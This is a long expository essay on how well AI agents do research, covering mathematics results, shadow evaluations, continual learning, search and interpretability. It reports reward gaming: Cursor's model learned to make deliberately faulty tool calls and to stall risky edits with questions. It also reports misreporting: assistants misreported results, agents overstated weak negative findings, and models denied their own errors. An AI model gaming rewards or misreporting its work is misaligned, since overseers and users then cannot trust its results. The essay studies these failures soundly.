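| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did the practical work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. One agent made a small discovery that interested the authors. Researchers already knew that training a model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

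After this good start, the agents went wrong in five ways. They misjudged what publishable research requires. They tested their hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and presented weak negative results as findings. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

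The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination, adding caveats and making smaller claims when they needed a better experiment or a different way of framing the question. Another copy of the model reviewed the drafts over fifteen rounds and never accepted one. Its reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, but these were mixed in with a large number of minor ones.

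In a closely related failure, the detector agent did not start again. It considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left and could have given the question to an assistant that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it wrote a paper about the negative result instead. A student may be reluctant to give up an approach after spending a year on it, but the agent had spent less than a day.

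The agents made poor use of their time and money. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check their budgets at any time. They also lost track of instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

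However, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no attempt by the models to hide or invent results. Assistants misreported results five times, and the main agent noticed each time.

To test whether the harness caused the failures, the researchers repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a more realistic set of data, but it also ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative result. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending nearly all the money in just over two days and leaving almost a hundred hours unused. This result makes it less likely that the failures come from one company's model or one piece of software.

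Two questions is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. The agents had six days for a question on which people had spent months, and they had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that core members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the team published the reviews so that others can check them, and the agents' own reviewers agreed that the drafts were not good enough.

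A more serious limitation is that all the models tested are now out of date. Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, was unsuitable because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, but so far the result covers only models from mid-2026.

### Why the two records differ

The table shows who did each part of the research in these cases.

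| Case | Question | Approach | Carrying it out | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Erdős | Model | Model | Nine mathematicians |
| October release | Mathematicians, with OpenAI selecting | Model | Model | Lean for some results, readers for the rest |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly Claude | Proof checkers |
| Elliptic curves | Mathematicians | Elkies's technique | People with AI tools | Calculation |
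| Proteins | OpenAI | Model, with specialised models | Models and a laboratory | Laboratory tests |
| Shadow evaluations | The papers' authors | Agent | Agent | Agent during the work, authors at the end |

No model chose the question in any of these cases, so the results are almost no evidence of whether a model could recognise a good question, which is a large part of what a doctorate teaches. The successes differed from the failures in the approach and in how the results were judged.

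Agents do very well at AI research when the result is a number, so their difficulty with research doesn't seem to come from the field itself. Kirgis and colleagues cite an automated search for faster ways to train a small language model, in which agents beat the human baseline. Nobody had to decide what counted as success, because the fastest training run that reached the required quality won.

An obvious explanation is that answers in mathematics can be checked, which matters in training because reinforcement learning needs scores. It is less clear how much checking matters during the work itself. Over half of the October results had no Lean proof, yet most have apparently held up so far. The shadow agents did have reviewers, which repeatedly rejected their drafts. The agents could learn from a rejection that the paper was not good enough, but not what a good one would look like.

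Kirgis and colleagues see a possible remedy in those reviews. If AI reviewers can distinguish good research from bad, developers could train models on open-ended projects using the reviewers' verdicts as rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The clarity of the question probably matters as much as the checking. It is clear what would settle a conjecture, so someone who tries six ways to prove one and fails knows they have proved nothing. The detector question didn't define what would count as an answer, so the agent could treat six failures as a negative result. It had to decide how much evidence was enough, and its standard was much too low. The effects of clarity and checking are hard to separate, because precise questions usually have checkable answers.

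Selection makes the contrast look larger than it is. OpenAI published the successes from about 4,000 attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues published everything. The model made progress on 9.3% of the mathematics problems. If an agent had the same chance with each research question, it would fail at both 82% of the time (0.907²). Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail at both a quarter of the time. The two scores are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail. The logs are better evidence, because similar mistakes appear in each run.

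A researcher who gives a model 4,000 problems also needs a quick way to find the few hundred good answers. The proof checker Lean provides this for mathematics, but if a model wrote 4,000 papers on personas or detectors, people would have to read them all. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think mathematics has the same problem. They regard a proof as part of mathematics only once people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and they expect mass releases to use up the limited attention this requires. Their objection is a weak reason to doubt that computer-checked theorems are true, but a stronger point about the fourth part of research, because checking proofs does not show which of 372 results deserve a year of someone's time.

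The weakest part can also limit how fast research goes overall. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose carrying out experiments takes 80% of a project and agents do it a hundred times faster. People still spend as long as before choosing the question and judging the results, so the project takes 20.8% of its former time (20% + 0.8%) and is only about 4.8 times as fast. This assumes that the proportions stay fixed, but researchers may well change how they work. If experiments take almost no time, trying ten questions might become easier than choosing carefully among them.

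### Whether the scores gave fair warning

Mathematics is the best test so far of whether exam results predict research ability, because the exam results came first. In mid-2024 high-school mathematics was still difficult for models. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and over the following year their scores on the hardest part of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to 88%. The unit distance disproof came ten months after the Olympiad.

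Some people read these signs correctly. Before that disproof, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* already predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved. It cited the steep rise in scores and several minor Erdős problems that models had recently settled. A Quanta Magazine journalist who began reporting on AI in mathematics in late 2025 expected to find a few niche uses, but by early 2026 could not avoid concluding that fundamental change was coming.

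The scores were a poor guide to how much would follow. A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly everything in it, and a score of 88% doesn't indicate whether they will next solve one open problem or hundreds. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described significant contributions that AI had made on its own, but also described several questions about their extent as unanswered. The October release came three months later, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

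Aschenbrenner's inference from rising scores to research thus held up well in mathematics, and those who dismissed it were wrong. But mathematics benchmarks are unusually close to mathematical research. A FrontierMath problem and an open conjecture both have a precise statement and a definite answer, and they differ mainly in that nobody yet knows the answer to the conjecture. For the shadow evaluations, twelve collaborators who work on AI gave a median chance of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, at which models had already scored well on benchmarks, but most of them correctly expected the agents to fall short in creativity and judgment, for which there were hardly any scores.

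## Memory, search and learning during the work

The agents' weights did not change during the six days of the shadow evaluations. A doctoral student who spent that time on the same question would develop a slightly better sense of which experiments are worth running, and she would bring it to her next project without looking anything up. The argument from student to model relies on this kind of learning, because people become good researchers mainly by doing research.

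Companies update their released models, but in large steps. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the interval at weeks to months, with one central update for all users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights. During a session, the model can use the information in its context window, and it can save notes to files for later sessions. Researchers call the ability to keep learning from new experience continual learning, and they disagree about whether it requires changing the model's weights.

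### Teaching the saxophone by letter

Patel (2025) argued that notes are no substitute for learning by practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In Patel's example, a teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to a new pupil who has never touched the instrument. However good the notes become, nobody will be able to play Charlie Parker just from reading them. Patel thinks people who use language models are in this teacher's position, because the model does not retain what it learned in earlier sessions.

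He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for podcast tasks such as tidying up transcripts, and rated the results five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became good once it had seen how he rewrote them, but by the next session it had lost this sense of his style. Automatic summaries did not solve the problem. The programming agent Claude Code would undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

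The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing is a physical skill that is hard to describe in words, while models mostly work with text. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi replied that a model's user can give it a million words of notes and restart it from the same state as often as he likes, which a music teacher cannot do with a pupil. To keep the improvement from being lost, Zvi suggested writing a comment in the code explaining why it should stay, as programmers already do.

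Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that users of programming agents rarely complain that the model is unfamiliar with their code. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code is a record of what people have learned, and said he didn't know how many other jobs have such a record. Amodei replied that, in programming, a model can get everything a new employee has to learn on the job by reading the code into its context window. Learning it might take the employee six months. Mathematics also has a very good record, in its definitions and proofs. A laboratory's record is worse, because nobody writes down everything a student picks up by watching a colleague work.

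Amodei described learning within the context window as a somewhat weaker and shorter form of learning on the job, and compared a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. At 1.3 tokens per word, a million tokens is about 770,000 words. Reading that many at 250 words a minute takes about 51 hours, while a doctorate takes years.

Saved notes can let the window cover even more work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model with a million-token window. Each task uses half the window and produces 1,000 tokens of notes. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half after 50 days, and by then the company may have a new model ready. But the notes only provide information, and any gain in intelligence has to come from the new model.

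A note is also useful only to a reader who can understand it. After months on a subject, a student can easily follow her own shorthand, while a model with fixed weights has to make sense of its notes afresh each time. This can work well, as it did for the model that translated Kalamang using a set of books. But those books explained the language in terms the model already knew, and notes on a really new idea could not always do that.

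Experiments with notes have had some success. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with fixed weights learned from feedback in their ordinary work, and that their stored notes also helped other models, whereas a student cannot pass on her experience so easily. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), from October, concludes that agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to write down. One system in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) keeps the whole history of the work, while another gives the model a notepad to update at every step. The notepad is smaller, but the model has to judge what will matter later, which is where Patel's summaries failed.

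Others expect retraining to be enough. In a reply to Patel, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described companies adding a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He gave even odds that models would learn on the job as people do by the end of 2028, while Patel's date was 2032. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but that these are differences of degree.

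Developers' spending is indirect evidence of how soon they expect models to learn on the job. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) observes that they pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job. This evidence is weak, though, because companies need a useful product to sell in the meantime.

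### Stored text and consulted text

Patel's model did better within a session partly because a model has much fuller access to the text in its window than to the text it was trained on. In his October 2025 interview with Karpathy, Patel illustrated this with the version of Llama 3 that has 70 billion weights. Each weight takes up 16 bits, and the training text had 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for

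(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) / (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

For each token in its context window, the same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results, which it uses to compute later tokens. That is 2.6 million bits, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. A model's answers about a book tend to be roughly correct, but they improve a lot if the user supplies the relevant chapter.

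The ratio of 35 million exaggerates the difference in information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Willison's *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, so 17 bits are enough to record which token occurred. The model computes the rest of the 2.6 million bits from the text and its own weights, and stores them to avoid recomputing them. Much of this is redundant. In *Cartridges* (2025), Hazy Research had a model generate questions and answers about a long text, then trained a compact store on the results. It worked as well as the usual store with 38.6 times less memory. But even 17 bits is more than 200 times 0.07, so the weights can hold only a small part of what the model has read. They also hold it very unevenly, because text that the model saw many times takes up a disproportionate amount of the space.

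At 320 kilobytes each, a million tokens would take up about 328 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a model this size need only 140 gigabytes (Willison, 2023, *Intro to Large Language Models*). Amodei considers longer windows an engineering problem, but Patel told him that people find models worse at taking everything into account when the window is very full.

A developer can instead train the model on the text until it no longer needs to consult the text. The Active Reading experiment showed that this takes an enormous number of study notes and works less well for questions that need reasoning.

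### Working memory and mathematics

Human working memory holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that adults can hold only about four separate items in it. Most people fail to multiply 347 by 286 without paper, even though each step is easy, because they have to remember each partial product (2,082, 27,760 and 69,400) while computing the next, then add them to get 99,242.

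Experts get around the limit on working memory by chunking, which means treating a familiar pattern as a single item. A mathematician may see a whole line of symbols as one known inequality. Chunking doesn't help much when the patterns in a problem are new.

Piffer (2026), in *AI Isn't Outthinking Mathematicians. It's Out-Remembering Them*, suggests that AI is strong in mathematics partly because it escapes this limit. A model can keep the problem, hundreds of equations and several abandoned approaches in its context window, and refer to any of them as it writes the next step. As evidence that memory matters, he cites research that tested children at age five and again six years later. Working memory at five predicted later reading and arithmetic better than IQ did, and still predicted them after the researchers controlled for IQ.

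This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Children with better working memory tend to do better at school mathematics, though this is weak evidence about professional mathematicians and even weaker evidence about machines. Mathematicians also use paper, and as Piffer says, a context window is more like a gigantic notebook than memory in the head. The model's advantage must therefore come mostly from how quickly it can use the notebook, since a person has to remember that a useful equation exists, find the page and read it again.

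A large context window was not enough by itself. Models could take in a million tokens more than a year before they could solve most of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. The window was not much use until reinforcement learning taught models to write long calculations and go back over them. One could test this directly by limiting how far back a strong model can look while it works on a proof, and measuring how quickly its success rate falls as the limit tightens.

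### Searching by repeated attempts

A model can also try a problem far more often than a person can. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same quantity that pass@*k* measures for *k* attempts. A reliable checker can then pick out a successful attempt.

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the chance per attempt is a small number *p*, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* attempts, so a chance of one in a thousand requires about 3,000. A mathematician who needed two weeks for each serious attempt would take more than eleven years to make 300, while a company can run 300 attempts by a model at once. A model that fails on almost every attempt at a problem may therefore be quite likely to solve it if it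 can make enough attempts.

The calculation depends on having a reliable checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Among 300 attempts there will be about 3 correct answers and 297 wrong ones, and the checker will accept about 15 of the wrong ones. An answer picked at random from the 18 accepted will be right only one time in six. Without a checker, one could choose the most common answer, but this fails if many attempts make the same mistake. Mathematics suits this kind of search very well because Lean accepts practically no false proofs.

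Even a perfect checker can't help when a model makes the same mistake on every attempt. Imagine a model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, the same as before, but 300 attempts at a randomly chosen problem still succeed only 1% of the time. Real models fall between these two cases. All of a model's attempts come from the same weights, so if it misreads a question once, it will probably misread it again. The model Sutskever described, which alternated between the same two bugs, could have continued for 300 rounds without fixing the program. Using another company's model helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

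A person's attempts are not independent either, but the dependence helps, because someone who has failed at a problem usually knows a bit more about it. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure adds one percentage point to the next, the chance of at least one success reaches 95% after 23 attempts. If the chance stayed at 1%, it would take about 300. Models can get some of this benefit by keeping failed attempts in the context window, and some researchers have gone further by letting the weights change during the search.

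*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts at a single unsolved problem. With an open model, the method gave the best known results on almost every problem the researchers tried, in areas including mathematics, writing faster code for computer chips and analyzing single cells. It also did significantly better than an earlier method that used the same model and amount of computation.

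*CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity to this kind of training, so that the model explores more. One of its tasks is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. One baseline is the best of 25,600 attempts by a model with fixed weights. This is a strong baseline, because that many independent attempts would find a solution with a one-in-ten-thousand chance per attempt about 92% of the time.

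Each attempt at these tasks receives a numerical score, which open-ended research does not provide. The training also serves a different purpose from a student's. The model only has to solve this one problem, while a student who spent a year on packing circles would be expected to learn something that helps with other problems.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Such changes are hard to make permanent because a network that learns something new often loses what it knew before. *CLaaS* (2026) traces research on this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, back to 1989. Training on a new task adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that task alone, with nothing to protect older tasks that use the same weights.

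For example, suppose a network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. An old task requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 4, and training has set both weights to 2. A new task requires only *w*₁ = 3. Training on the new task moves *w*₁ to 3 but leaves *w*₂ at 2, because the new task doesn't depend on *w*₂. The sum becomes 5, so the network fails at the old task. Setting *w*₁ to 3 and *w*₂ to 1 would have satisfied both tasks.

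People forget too, but learning Italian does not make them forget arithmetic. According to Transformer, this is partly because the brain has two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons with little overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly, rather like an artificial network. Karpathy suggested to Patel that sleep moves some of the day's experience into more permanent memory, and said that language models have no equivalent.

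The usual way to reduce forgetting is to mix old training material in with the new. This takes more training the more a model has learned, since there is more to rehearse. Larger models may also forget, as *CLaaS* cites research in which forgetting got worse with model size.

### Models that keep learning

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried changing far fewer weights. They replaced part of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. To teach the model a fact, they updated the 500 slots that it uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text, leaving the slots it uses for general purposes unchanged.

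The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on a different set of general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, its score fell by 89%. It fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights, and by 11% with the new method. With the new method, the model also learned at least as many of the new facts as with the others. The improvement is large, but learning a thousand separate facts is a much smaller problem than learning the skills of a researcher.

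*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training skills as well as facts into a model's weights, using what the model can already do with text in its window. The model first answers a question by itself. The training program then calculates how likely the same model would be to produce each token if it had also seen an expert's answer, and adjusts the weights towards those probabilities. On a test of using software tools, the model got 42% of the tasks right by itself and 100% with the expert's answers in its window, which left a large gap for the training to narrow.

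A model with 7 billion weights learned to answer chemistry questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in turn, and kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill as soon as training on the next one started. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including those to indirect questions such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

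| How the model got the information | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The result on the indirect questions is more impressive, because models often fail to use what they have just learned. The model probably forgets less with this method because it trains on its own answers, which keeps the changes small. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar benefit when a model practised programming. The model learned the new task and lost less on three unrelated tests, with a better overall balance of learning and forgetting than under DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method.

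Self-distillation takes about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. It works better in larger models, which learn better from an example in the context window. In a model with 3 billion weights it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while in one with 14 billion it did seven percentage points better. But three skills are far fewer than a person learns in a career, and the method requires an expert's answer to learn from. A doctoral student starts with such answers and later works on questions nobody has answered.

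At least one company, the programming software maker Cursor, already trains a model continually on its users' reactions. It releases a new version of the model, Composer, as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In a comparative test with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

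These gains are modest for so much experience, although small improvements several times a day could add up. Composer also learns from the reactions of many users, whereas a student may change how she works after one remark from her supervisor. The rewards also taught the model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a faulty call whenever it was likely to fail at a task. Later it began asking users questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the rewards, but it had thousands of user reactions to draw on. An agent learning from its own research would have far fewer, and would have to judge most of the work itself.

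## How models compute their answers

Cursor's model learned to make faulty tool calls because its rewards depended on the outcome of each attempt, regardless of how the model reached it. Exams also mostly judge results, but this rarely matters with students. A student who consistently adds two-digit numbers correctly almost certainly knows how to carry, and will be able to add four-digit numbers too. A model's correct answers are weaker evidence that it uses a method that works on new problems.

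Researchers can try to find out how a model computes its answers by examining the computation inside it, as the field of interpretability does, or by drawing inferences from its mistakes.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model computes each token in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number from the results of earlier layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the sum 36 + 59 through the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered without writing out any steps. They looked for features (patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable) and worked out which features activate which others.

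The model could have memorized the answer. It could also have used the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 is 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. The researchers found that it did neither:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum. In the full research paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the estimate is about 92.
2. Another path used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
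3. The model then combined the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

This works if the estimate is off by no more than 4, because 95 is the only number from 88 to 96 that ends in 5. If the estimate could be off by 7, 85 would fit too. The method has no step that corresponds to carrying, so the estimate determines whether the answer is in the eighties or the nineties, as the carried 1 does in ordinary addition.

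The full paper reports that the features in the last-digit path were also active when the model worked out the year of a journal from its volume number, so the path is more than a stored answer to one sum. An unusual method is not a defect in itself. To add 36 and 59, many people would add 60 to 36 and take away 1.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own method of calculating during training.

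### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied all four basic operations in four open models. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron becomes active when the result lies between 150 and 180, as it does for 226 − 68, and makes the numbers in that range more probable.

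Several rules together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. A second favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three. A fourth rule that favours results from 140 to 165 makes 158 the most probable answer.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. To test whether the model uses these rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell much more on problems to which the rule applied than on other problems. The average drop was only 29 points, from 95%, because other rules still supported the right answer.

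Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer less support in total, so the mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. The researchers also followed the rules through the training of another model, Pythia, and found them from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. Pythia did not later switch to a general method, unlike the small networks that memorized arithmetic tables and then found the rule.

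A child who has learned column addition can add numbers of any length, but a model's rules about particular ranges of numbers work only for ranges that were common in its training data. This fits Kannegieter's evidence that GPT-4 did badly with numbers of five or more digits. Current models can avoid the problem by writing out the steps or running a program. Whether a model relies on such rules may also depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that processes single digits might work differently.

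### Predicting orbits without the law of force

In 1609 Johannes Kepler published his discovery that planets move in ellipses, which lets astronomers predict a planet's position. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

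Researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets, and the model had to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* · *m*₁ · *m*₂ / *r*²

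where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a small number of true forces and looked at how it filled in the rest. The reasoning behind this probe is that a learner with little data has to rely on what it already assumes. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few examples to work out the other forces.

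Given 1% of the forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple statistical method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find the law.

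Kepler didn't know the law of force, so the model's failure to find it is weak evidence that the model is less able than humans. The five formulas are more worrying, because they suggest that the model had not learned a single concept of force that it could apply everywhere.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated to the model as distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Without one, it could not measure distance or compute a force that depends on it. Liu and colleagues instead gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from its own small errors.

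They also varied how many past positions the model could see. Newton's law requires only two. If **r**ₙ is the planet's current position and **r**ₙ₋₁ the previous one, the next is approximately

**r**ₙ₊₁ = 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ + **a** · Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term adds the effect of the sun's pull, where **a** is the acceleration the pull causes and Δ*t* is the time between observations. A model given only two positions has to compute the pull, while a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse and extend it.

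To find out which method each model used, the researchers tried to compute the force and the shape of the ellipse with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. In the table, 1 means the probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

| | Two past positions | A hundred past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
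| Errors in long predictions | Larger | Smaller |

The same kind of network can therefore represent either Kepler's account or Newton's. But the researchers got Newton's only by restricting the model's input, and they chose the restriction using their knowledge of the law. The model with Kepler's account also predicted better. Training that rewards only prediction does not favor the deeper explanation, whereas a physics student has teachers and examiners who insist on it.

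### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force problem to three general-purpose models of the time: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten of 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, although any of these models could have stated Newton's law. The researchers did not tell the models in the prompt that the numbers were forces, which made the task harder than a textbook problem.

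*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap between stating an idea and using it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

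The paper explains precisely why a short exam can work for people. Let *f*\* be the correct understanding of a concept and *F*ₕ the set of ways people actually understand or misunderstand it. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if anyone with an understanding *f* in *F*ₕ who answers all of *S* correctly must have *f* = *f*\*. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that is not in *F*ₕ, and could then answer all of *S* correctly but still make mistakes elsewhere.

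The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The next table shows how often the models made mistakes with concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an example fits the concept | About 28%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Writing an example | 40% |
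| Changing an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

(The paper gives the first figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 corresponds to guessing.)

Models also gave inconsistent answers. When GPT-4o wrote an example and later judged it, the two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason. Reasoning did not help in a second test, where models answered new questions about a concept and then graded their own answers. The grades were wrong 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o.

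The weakest part of the argument is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but did not give the whole test to people. Physics teachers have known for decades that students can state Newton's laws and pass the exam but still misapply the laws. In 1992 David Hestenes and colleagues published a test of everyday questions about force, such as whether a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car in a collision than the car pushes on the truck. The forces are equal, but many students who could solve standard problems got such questions wrong. But their errors followed a few common patterns, which supports the paper's more modest claim that teachers can predict how people will misunderstand something.

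All seven models are now old. Research from 2026 has found related failures in newer models, but on different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the rates in the table have fallen. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with subtle errors deliberately added. All the models accepted 69 of them. Sometimes a model mentioned the error in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition, apparently because the term was so familiar.

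*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on problems that look standard but where the standard method fails. The researchers calculated in advance the wrong number each shortcut would give, and several models produced exactly those numbers. In the clearest case, seven of nine combinations of model and settings did so. Letting the models reason reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. This failure makes models look more like students, who commonly use a familiar formula without checking whether it applies.

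Models may be even worse at noticing their own mistakes. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models worked through problems in three invented systems of physics and were then asked whether they had made any errors. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error, the model denied it. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the shadow evaluations, in which agents were poor judges of their own research.

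### Where models and people agree

Other studies have found human concepts inside models. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in its network. Many of them, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, became readable during training.

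Over the history of chess, human players began with a few popular openings and gradually tried more, while AlphaZero began with nearly random moves and narrowed its choice. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were outside ordinary chess knowledge and showed examples of them to four grandmasters. All four then got better at solving positions based on those ideas, so even these unfamiliar concepts were close enough to human ones for experts to learn.

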